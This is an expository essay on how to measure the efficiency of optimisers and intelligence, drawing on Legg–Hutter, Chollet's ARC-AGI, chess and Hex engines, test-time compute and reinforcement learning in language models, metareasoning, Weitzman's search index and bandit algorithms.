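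He conceded that his division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one solver ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. If one uses less time and the other less energy, there may be no way to rank them. A partial ordering is weaker than a score, but it still supports his claim that human engineers are better optimisers than natural selection. He argues that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

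A more efficient searcher may still lose to one that makes many more tries. If each try by a careful searcher is worth 100 blind ones, a blind searcher that makes 1,000 times as many tries in the same period does the equivalent of ten times as much search. It keeps this advantage only while it has the resources for the extra tries. The ranking of methods can also change with the budget, since one method may do well on a small computer but gain little from a larger one. Any measure of efficiency therefore needs to specify the task, the budget and which resources count.

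### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids these choices by leaving computing costs out. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. The score of an agent π is

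Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple ones count most. One of their examples is a game that gives a reward whenever the player's action differs from its previous one. A very short program can describe this game, and an agent that learns to alternate between two actions gets the maximum reward.

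Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one, since that program can exploit simple patterns in many environments. The number of positions Deep Blue examines is not counted in its score. If the computer and the grandmaster always chose the same chess moves, chess would add the same amount to both their scores, even if the computer examined 10¹⁰⁰ positions for each move. Their scores could differ only because of what they do in other environments.

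AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and every possible future, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. On this measure, the most intelligent possible agent is also the one that searches the most.

Legg and Hutter argue that including a limit on resources in the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real agent has limited resources, there is no need to mention them, and if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller, which fits how people normally use the word. But they also consider it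 a key goal of AI research to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky is more about terminology than about what matters. Their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from experience, even if those agents compute a great deal.

The measure relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Nobody can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

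Giving simple environments more weight is also questionable. Legg and Hutter justify it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, an average over problems means little unless we specify which problems matter.

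### Learning from few examples

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, returns to efficiency but measures it in information. He argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, since a developer can buy it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Intelligence, for him, is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Each task contributes roughly

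skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

which he weights by the value of the task and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

He measures the last three terms against the shortest program that does the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system starts with 200 bits of relevant information, its priors are 0.2. If it then receives 300 bits of new, relevant information, its experience is 0.3. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that remains unexplained by the system's starting state and the simplest solution to the training examples. If that share is 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A system that reached the same skill but needed 600 bits of experience would get 0.625.

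A small example shows why the simplest solution may not be enough. A system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right, but it is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for the unexpected takes a longer program, so he is warier than Legg and Hutter of the simplest answer that fits the past.

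A chess program that already plays well when the test begins scores poorly on Chollet's measure of intelligence, because it has almost nothing left to learn. Whether it examines 100 positions or 200 million makes no difference, since the formula has no term for computation. A solver could try billions of programs on each task and still score highly if it needed few examples. It would do badly if it just kept the shortest program that fitted the examples, since according to Chollet this works only when the generalisation difficulty is zero. He lists using computation, time and energy efficiently, and avoiding risk, as separate qualities that others could add to the formula.

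He does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning skills efficiently, but treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose later versions are called ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid. The tasks assume only the kind of knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not program in the answers.

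The solver gets three tries per grid. The median grid is nine squares by ten, which ten colours can fill in 10⁹⁰ ways, so blind guessing won't work. But a program can generate any number of possible rules and check them against the example pairs before it uses a try. The original score limited examples and guesses but not computation, so a system could make up for a poorly guided search with more computation.

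Reporting a cost per task reveals some of that computation. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task. A price allows comparisons between very different systems, but it also depends on the cost of chips and the company's pricing. If computing became half as expensive, the cost per task could halve without any improvement in the search. The cost per task also leaves out most of the cost of training.

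ARC-AGI-3 puts the system in interactive environments and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. This is closer to what Chollet means by experience, since each action gives the system new information. Counting actions penalises random attempts in the environment but not long calculations between actions. A system that worked through a million plans before each action could therefore look as efficient as a person who saw the right action at once.

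A result from September 2026 shows how much scores can also depend on the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information is in the model's context as it works. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare the model with others.

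The higher figure still fairly measures what the model and that harness can do together, but it cannot show that the model alone is a better learner, because both tests used the same model. In Chollet's terms, any useful knowledge in the harness counts among the system's priors, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. Counting actions leaves out the work of designing the harness, much as counting chess positions leaves out the grandmaster's years of study.

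## How learned judgement and search trade off

Programmers can measure the value of a chess program's training far more easily than the value of a grandmaster's years of study, because they can count the positions the program examines and switch off its search to see how well it still plays.

### Fewer positions, better chosen

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine's longer searches in that match averaged 126 million positions a second, on 480 purpose-built chips. The builders wanted the search to be "highly non-uniform", so it followed forcing moves, such as checks and threats, further than others. It judged positions by more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most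 of its time on the evaluation. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the rematch which change mattered more.

DeepMind's AlphaZero examines far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, a conventional champion program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. With a minute for each move, that comes to 4.8 million positions against 4.2 billion. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

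These counts make AlphaZero's saving in computation look larger than it was. Running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation did, and the two programs used different hardware. Training AlphaZero also took a lot of computation. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, in which 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated practice games. With the same total chip time, the four-chip machine that played the match could have made 300,000 moves at a minute each, ignoring differences between generations of chip.

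### How search becomes judgement

Like AlphaDev, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network's settings are random at first, and the program is given only the rules of chess. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The search then follows many lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have had few visits. The probabilities keep the search on a handful of moves, but the preference for rarely visited moves sometimes leads it to try one to which the network gave a low probability. At the end of a line, the program uses the network's estimate v instead of playing on to the end of the game. Each move's share of the visits gives a new set of probabilities, π, which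 AlphaZero uses to choose its move.

Suppose the network gives a tempting capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet move 10 per cent. The search follows 400 lines and finds that the capture loses the queen five moves later. By the end, 60 of the lines have gone to the capture and 300 to the quiet move, so their new probabilities are 15 and 75 per cent. These are better than the network's own, but finding them took 400 lines of search.

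AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the estimate gets closer to the actual result, and the second as the network's probabilities get closer to those of the search. In the example, the network learns to favour the quiet move at once, in that position and in similar ones. The next search starts from this better judgement and can spend its 400 lines on something else.

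AlphaZero's training is a bounded form of self-improvement. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training data. But like AlphaDev, AlphaZero cannot change its own training method. Each network also learns only one game, and its progress must stop once the search no longer finds better moves than the network. The loop also needs a reliable evaluator. The network's estimates guide the search and may be wrong, but the rules of chess determine who won.

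### Chess without search

Switching off a chess program's search shows how much judgement its network has acquired. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports Elo ratings from a tournament that included programs with and without search. (A 400-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent.) A version of AlphaZero was rated 2470 when it ran 400 simulations per move, and 1992 when it just picked the move leading to the position its network valued most. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, was rated 2858 with search and 2418 without.

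Leela without search therefore played nearly as well as AlphaZero with search. The better judgement of Leela's much stronger network made up for almost all the search, but search was still almost as useful to Leela, adding 440 points compared with 478 for AlphaZero.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, which learned by imitating a program that searches instead of by playing against itself. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to score each legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these scores, 15.3 billion in all. To play, the network scores each legal move (there are usually about 30) and picks the best, without considering any replies. Against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Memorising the training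 data could not explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the data.

| Program | Positions examined per move | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 23 billion in three minutes | features chosen by people |
| Stockfish, 2017 match | 4.2 billion in one minute | features chosen by people |
| AlphaZero, 2017 match | 4.8 million in one minute | games against itself |
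| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | about 30 | Stockfish's scores |

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was 2299, well below the 2713 of the Stockfish setting it had learned from. One possible reason is that people resign lost games while programs play on. Stockfish had scored every forced win as 100 per cent, however long it took, so the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. When the network rated its top five moves all at least 99 per cent sure to win, the researchers let Stockfish check them and choose, so the network's results include a little help from search.

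The network may also do something like search internally. In tests with a smaller version, spreading the same number of parameters over 16 layers instead of two raised the share of chess puzzles it solved from 55 to 81 per cent. Extra layers allow more steps of calculation, but going from 16 to 32 didn't improve the result further.

Learning here mostly moved the search from play to the preparation of training data. Stockfish's scoring would have taken one processor 8,864 days, about as long as choosing 500 million moves at 1.5 seconds each. Even if training and running the network had taken no computing time, it would have saved time overall only after replacing Stockfish on more than 500 million positions.

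Later networks need even less computation during play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by running once per move. But the strongest programs still search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17, which combines alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation, as the strongest engine of its time.

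### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits this purpose because a researcher can make it harder by enlarging the board.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents at different stages of training and had each pair play 1,024 games to calculate their Elo ratings. The best agents matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

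Jones trained all the agents with searches of 64 positions, then varied the search during play on the 9×9 board from one position to 512. An agent trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. If one agent needs to search 225 positions per move to reach a given strength, an agent with ten times the training needs about 15, and one with a hundred times the training needs only one, so it doesn't look ahead.

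Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

The exchange rate implies a rule for dividing computation between training and search. Let T be the computation spent on training, s the computation spent on search per move, and M the number of moves the program will have to choose. At a fixed playing strength, s is proportional to T^(−1.18), because ten times as much training cuts the search needed by a factor of 15, which is about 10^1.18. The total computation, T + Ms, is then lowest when T = 1.18 × Ms, which puts about 54 per cent of it into training. A program that has more moves to choose should therefore train more and search less on each. This rule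 holds only until the search shrinks to a single position, and the exchange rate comes from one game on one size of board.

The training needed for perfect play also grew far more slowly than the number of possible board arrangements. Each cell of a Hex board can be empty, black or white, so a 9×9 board has about 10³⁴ times as many arrangements as a 3×3 board. Over the same range, the training needed grew by a factor of roughly 118,000, or about sevenfold for each one-cell increase in board width.

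An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. Jones points out that the same figure comes from a game of pure luck in which one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins. Each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps each agent has a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, and the agent with the best strategy wins. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength also rises predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

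### What the bitter lesson says

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that can use more computation, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their methods. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off and a more general method overtook theirs. Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

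Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. It does not rank one above the other or favour blind search. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it still fits the lesson well because it learned its judgement by playing instead of getting it from grandmasters. Sutton objects to people writing the guidance for a search by hand. He wants AI systems that "can discover like we can", which could include systems that discover how to search less.

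His argument also depends on computation getting cheaper. He grants that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. The essay is therefore little help in deciding what a system should do with a fixed stock of chips over the next month.

Some of the evidence from chess is more mixed than the essay suggests. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive, deep search, but its builders spent most of their effort before the rematch on hand-designed features. Knowledge of chess still helps neural networks too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes how Leela's developers adapted their network to the game. Ruoss and colleagues report that this network outperforms their own plain network of similar size while using less computation. Sutton could answer that he expects such advantages in the short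 run, but his claim is hard to disprove because the essay gives no date by which they should disappear.

### Many tries at one question

Developers of language models can also spend computation either on training a model or at test time, when the model works on a question it has received. The first large studies of this choice, from 2024, showed how the gains from test-time computation depend on the difficulty of the question. Their scores are out of date because far more capable models have replaced the ones they tested.

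In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) asked models the same questions up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, one open model solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 per cent. More attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts with the open model solved 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

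More attempts helped only when a model already had some ability. On programming contest problems, coverage for one small model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent over 10,000 attempts. Models in the Pythia family solved none in the same number of attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

Coverage usually grows slowly because the easy questions are solved first, and the hard ones that remain take many more attempts each. If a model's success rates on a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so it takes ten times as many attempts to cut this share to about a tenth. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slow growth that Brown and colleagues observed to this spread of difficulty.

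A correct answer also helps only if the system can recognise it. On a set of mathematics problems, one model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 per cent of problems with 100 samples each, and for 98.4 per cent with 10,000. When a single answer was chosen by majority vote or with a learned scorer, the share it got right rose by less than one percentage point, to 41.4 per cent.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between writing independent answers to a mathematics problem and revising one answer. Revision worked better on easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right. A mixture of revision and independent attempts worked better on harder questions, where the first approach might not be worth revising. By choosing the method according to difficulty, the researchers could match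 best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation. However, they judged difficulty from 2,048 answers to each question and did not count the computation used to produce them, so the saving assumes that each question's difficulty is already known.

With enough test-time computation, a small model could beat one 14 times as large on questions the small model sometimes got right. On the hardest questions, extra attempts helped very little, and training a larger model was a better use of computation. Agents playing Hex could trade training for search over a wide range, but for these language models, search was a poor substitute for training when the model's proposals were almost never right.

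The best method also depends on whether tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) or time is scarcer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which one long chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than several attempts run in parallel, but the parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

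Developers also train language models on the models' own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. As in AlphaZero, the model learns judgement from the results of search. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play, so many people expected language models to acquire new abilities in the same way.

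Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after such training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

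Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model's average chance of solving each problem at least once would be 96 per cent. The trained model's would be 50 per cent, because it would almost certainly solve the first problem but could not solve the second however many attempts it made.

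Yue and colleagues concluded that the training concentrates a model's attempts on solutions it could already reach. They found that base models solved nearly all the problems that their trained versions solved. To check that the base models weren't just guessing, they looked at 25 hard school-level problems that one base model occasionally got right, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Their evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning is thinner, because it comes from answers to only two problems. They left open whether training on a much larger scale would change the outcome.

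The training has difficulty with problems that are new to the model. In some of the experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all eight answers are wrong 99 per cent of the time, so there is usually no correct answer to reinforce. AlphaZero avoids this difficulty because it plays against itself, and it wins some of those games even when it plays badly.

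*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an early reply, challenged the measure. It counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that the training does promote correct reasoning. Checking the reasoning matters for mathematics, where a model can reach the right number by luck. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where the check matters less because a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

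Other replies concern what should count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small gains multiply over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it completes 50 steps without a mistake about once in 56 million attempts. If training raises the figure to 95 per cent, it succeeds about once in 13. On this view, both sides can be right, because the model hasn't learned any new kind of step but can now solve problems that it couldn't have solved before with any practical amount of sampling.

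Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that were absent from training. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first feeds into the second. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46 to 74 per cent. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, training on separate skills did not reliably help models to combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

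*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports the most direct test. It follows problems that a base model failed to solve in 256 attempts and finds that training made a noticeable share of them solvable. Over time, the model also stopped solving other problems, which increasingly offset this gain, so the total can fall despite real progress. Some of the apparent gain may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without training.

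Researchers agree more about the losses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also found that training can make a model's existing successes more reliable while it loses access to other correct solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one turns up. Training should therefore depend on how much search is planned for later. A model that will get one attempt per problem gains from concentrating on its best approach, but one that will get thousands also needs to keep its unlikely approaches.

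Outside help can get a model past problems it never solves on its own. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, training on solutions written by a stronger model, widened the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning. A teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond its limit, then reinforcement learning makes the new approach reliable. The paper reports gains with both one attempt and 256. This is good evidence that models can go beyond their starting point, but weaker evidence that they can do so alone. The most capable model has no stronger teacher, so it has to find its first correct solutions by searching. That is practical if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but if only one in a billion does, the model would need better guidance before it had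 anything to learn from.

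## How much to search, and when more search misleads

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a solution worth $1,000, an attempt is worth $1 on average. Searching is then very profitable at a cent per attempt, but loses money at $2. An optimiser can therefore keep searching as long as the expected gain from another attempt exceeds its cost. It has to estimate that gain, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the evaluator makes mistakes.

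### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out this idea for computer programs in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They separated actions, which change the world, from computations, which only help a program choose between actions. The value of a computation is the average improvement it makes to the choice, minus a penalty for the time or computing power it uses. Once no computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing and act.

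Suppose a program has to choose between plan A, worth 10, and plan B, worth either 14 or 2 with equal probability. B is worth 8 on average, so without more information the program would choose A. A simulation that revealed B's true worth would let it switch half the time and gain 4, so the simulation is worth 2 on average, before accounting for the resources it uses. If B could only be worth 9 or 7, the same simulation would be worthless, because the program would choose A either way. Likewise, a chess program with only one legal move gains nothing by analysing the position, however difficult it is.

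A program that considers only its next computation can stop searching too early. Suppose A is worth 10, and B is worth 8 plus two unknown amounts, each +1.5 or −1.5 and each revealed by a separate simulation. One simulation could raise the estimate for B to at most 9.5, which wouldn't change the choice. Running both would show a quarter of the time that B is worth 11, for an average gain of 0.25. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation in a way that covers such cases. The definition assumes that the program continues in the best possible way after each computation, and it subtracts a penalty for the later computations too.

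Finding the best sequence of computations for solving a problem is usually much harder than solving the problem itself. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls it intractable, but notes that programs that looked only one step ahead when choosing computations have planned better than programs that ignored the value of their computations.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models. It contrasts a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle, who has to react at once, with someone choosing a retirement investment, who should think slowly. For AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) counts the time an agent spends reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. Computation and action are hard to separate here, because a tool that returns information may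 also click buttons to get it.

### Which option to try first

The general problem has no neat solution, but the economist Martin Weitzman found one for an important special case in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagines closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. You know the fee for opening each box and the probabilities of what it contains. You open boxes one at a time in any order, stop whenever you like, and keep only the best reward you have found. The boxes might represent employers, shops or research projects.

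Weitzman gives each box an index z, the reward you would have to hold already for opening the box to be no better than stopping. If X is the unknown reward and waiting costs nothing, z solves

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's reward exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't. You should open the boxes in order of index, highest first, and stop once you hold a reward above the index of every box still closed.

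Suppose option A pays 10 for certain and costs 1 to try. Its index z solves 1 = 10 − z, so z is 9. Option B pays 50 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing, and costs 2 to try. Its index solves 2 = 0.2 × (50 − z), so z is 40. It is better to try B first because its index is higher, even though its average payoff after costs is 8 and A's is 9.

Trying B first earns 15.2 on average, compared with 15 for trying A first, because B succeeds one time in five and you can then stop and avoid the cost of A. If you tried A first, you would go on to B anyway, because a reward of 10 is far below B's index. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, observes of a similar pair of boxes that your next step after opening the safer one is the same whatever you found.

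Rewards below z have no effect on the index. If B's failures were worth 8 instead of nothing, B would be much more valuable, but its index would still be 40. Spreading the high rewards further apart raises the index, so Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". The benefit of the right order can be small, though. In his own example, one new production process would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, and another would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The second costs more to develop and takes twice as long. Developing it first still raises the expected value, but only from 55.9 to 56.3.

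Weitzman's formula also gives a stopping point when all the boxes are alike, as in repeated sampling from one source. Suppose each draw reduces the final payoff by 1 per cent of the average score. If scores follow an exponential distribution, the best rule is to accept the first score above 4.6 times the average, which takes 100 draws on average. If they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the threshold rises to 25 times the average, and reaching it takes 2,500 draws on average.

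If the cost of each draw falls to a tenth, an optimiser in the exponential case should make ten times as many draws and spend the same in total. In the Pareto case, it should make a hundred times as many and spend ten times as much. Cheaper computing can therefore raise an optimiser's total spending on search, but only if outstanding candidates are common enough to justify the extra draws.

The rule depends on several conditions that AI research doesn't meet. One is that you can open every box if you want to. With only one try in the example above, you should choose A. Another is that you learn nothing about the other boxes by opening one, whereas a failed experiment often casts doubt on related ideas. Laboratories also run many experiments at once and abandon unpromising ones halfway, and Weitzman found both very hard to model. He thought it plausible that you should open a box earlier if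 you can learn something about the rest from its contents, but he had no simple formula for how much earlier.

### Choosing among the same options repeatedly

A search program may have to choose repeatedly between a few sources of candidates, such as two language models, without knowing how often each one succeeds. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each try brings a reward and some information about the source. If the program always uses the source with the best record so far, an unlucky start can make it neglect the better source forever. Dividing its tries equally between two sources wastes half of them on the worse one.

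A standard solution, UCB1, tries each source once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n),

where t is the total number of tries so far, n is the number from that source, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a source gets more tries and grows slowly while the source waits.

Suppose one source has succeeded in 54 of 90 tries and another in 4 of 10. The first has an average of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.32, for a total of 0.92. The second has an average of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.96, for a total of 1.36, so UCB1 tries the second source next. If that source keeps succeeding 40 per cent of the time, it gets about 25 more tries before UCB1 returns to the first. If the true rates are 60 and 40 per cent, a standard bound shows that UCB1 uses the worse source for fewer than 2,800 of the first million tries,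 on average.

AlphaZero's tree search uses a rule related to UCB1. UCB1 aims for the highest total reward, so it suits a system that benefits from every success but can mislead one that will keep only its best candidate. For example, a source whose candidates always score 0.6 has a higher average than one whose candidates score 1 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise, but only the second can produce a 1. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) considers problems where the payoff depends on all the prizes found. These problems combine features of Weitzman's boxes and of bandits.

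### How many variants to generate

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much faster an evolving population adapts if its members can search for better behaviour. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states. Every individual bets on a state, and only those that bet correctly have offspring. If the first state occurs 60 per cent of the time, a family line grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its members bet on that state. A line that always bet on the likelier state would die out the first time the other occurred. Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by the growth a line loses by betting in the wrong proportions. For small errors, this loss rises with the square of the error.

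The best proportion then changes permanently, for example from 40 to 60 per cent, when only one individual in 10,000 already bets in the new way. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting:

- In Darwinian evolution, each line keeps its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the well-adapted line outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted line also learns. In each generation it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
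- In agent-directed evolution, the line also generates n variants of its behaviour before learning. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to some maximum, and an evaluator keeps the best.

In the main example, learning closes 10 per cent of the gap per generation and a variant closes between 0 and 50 per cent. Reducing lost growth to 1 per cent of its initial level takes 145 generations on average with Darwinian evolution and 22 with Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution takes 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

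Most of that improvement comes from the agent's extra step towards the target, which covers a quarter of the gap on average. This step makes the agent adapt faster than the Lamarckian line even with only one variant, when there is nothing to choose between. Selecting the best of ten variants accounts only for the fall from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

The return to more variants depends on the largest step that a variant can take. In the most favourable case, where a variant can close almost the whole gap, n variants raise the long-run rate at which lost growth shrinks by 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or roughly 2 ln n. (The same sum gives the expected best of n draws from an exponential distribution.) On harder problems the gain has a ceiling. If no variant can close more than half the gap, search can add at most 1.39 to the rate, and ten variants already add 1.22.

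For an agent that pays for its search, Lo and Zhao set the cost of learning at one unit per generation and the cost of each variant at c. The long-run cost of adapting is then proportional to

(1 + cn) ÷ (rate from learning + rate from search).

With the settings of the main example and c = 0.1, the formula gives the lowest cost at three variants per generation. If variants cost a tenth as much, the best number is eleven. If c stays at 0.1 but a variant can close almost the whole gap, the best number is six. Each extra variant achieves less on hard problems, so an agent trying to save money should search less on them.

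An agent that cares only about speed and can test variants in parallel should generate as many as its resources allow. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow.

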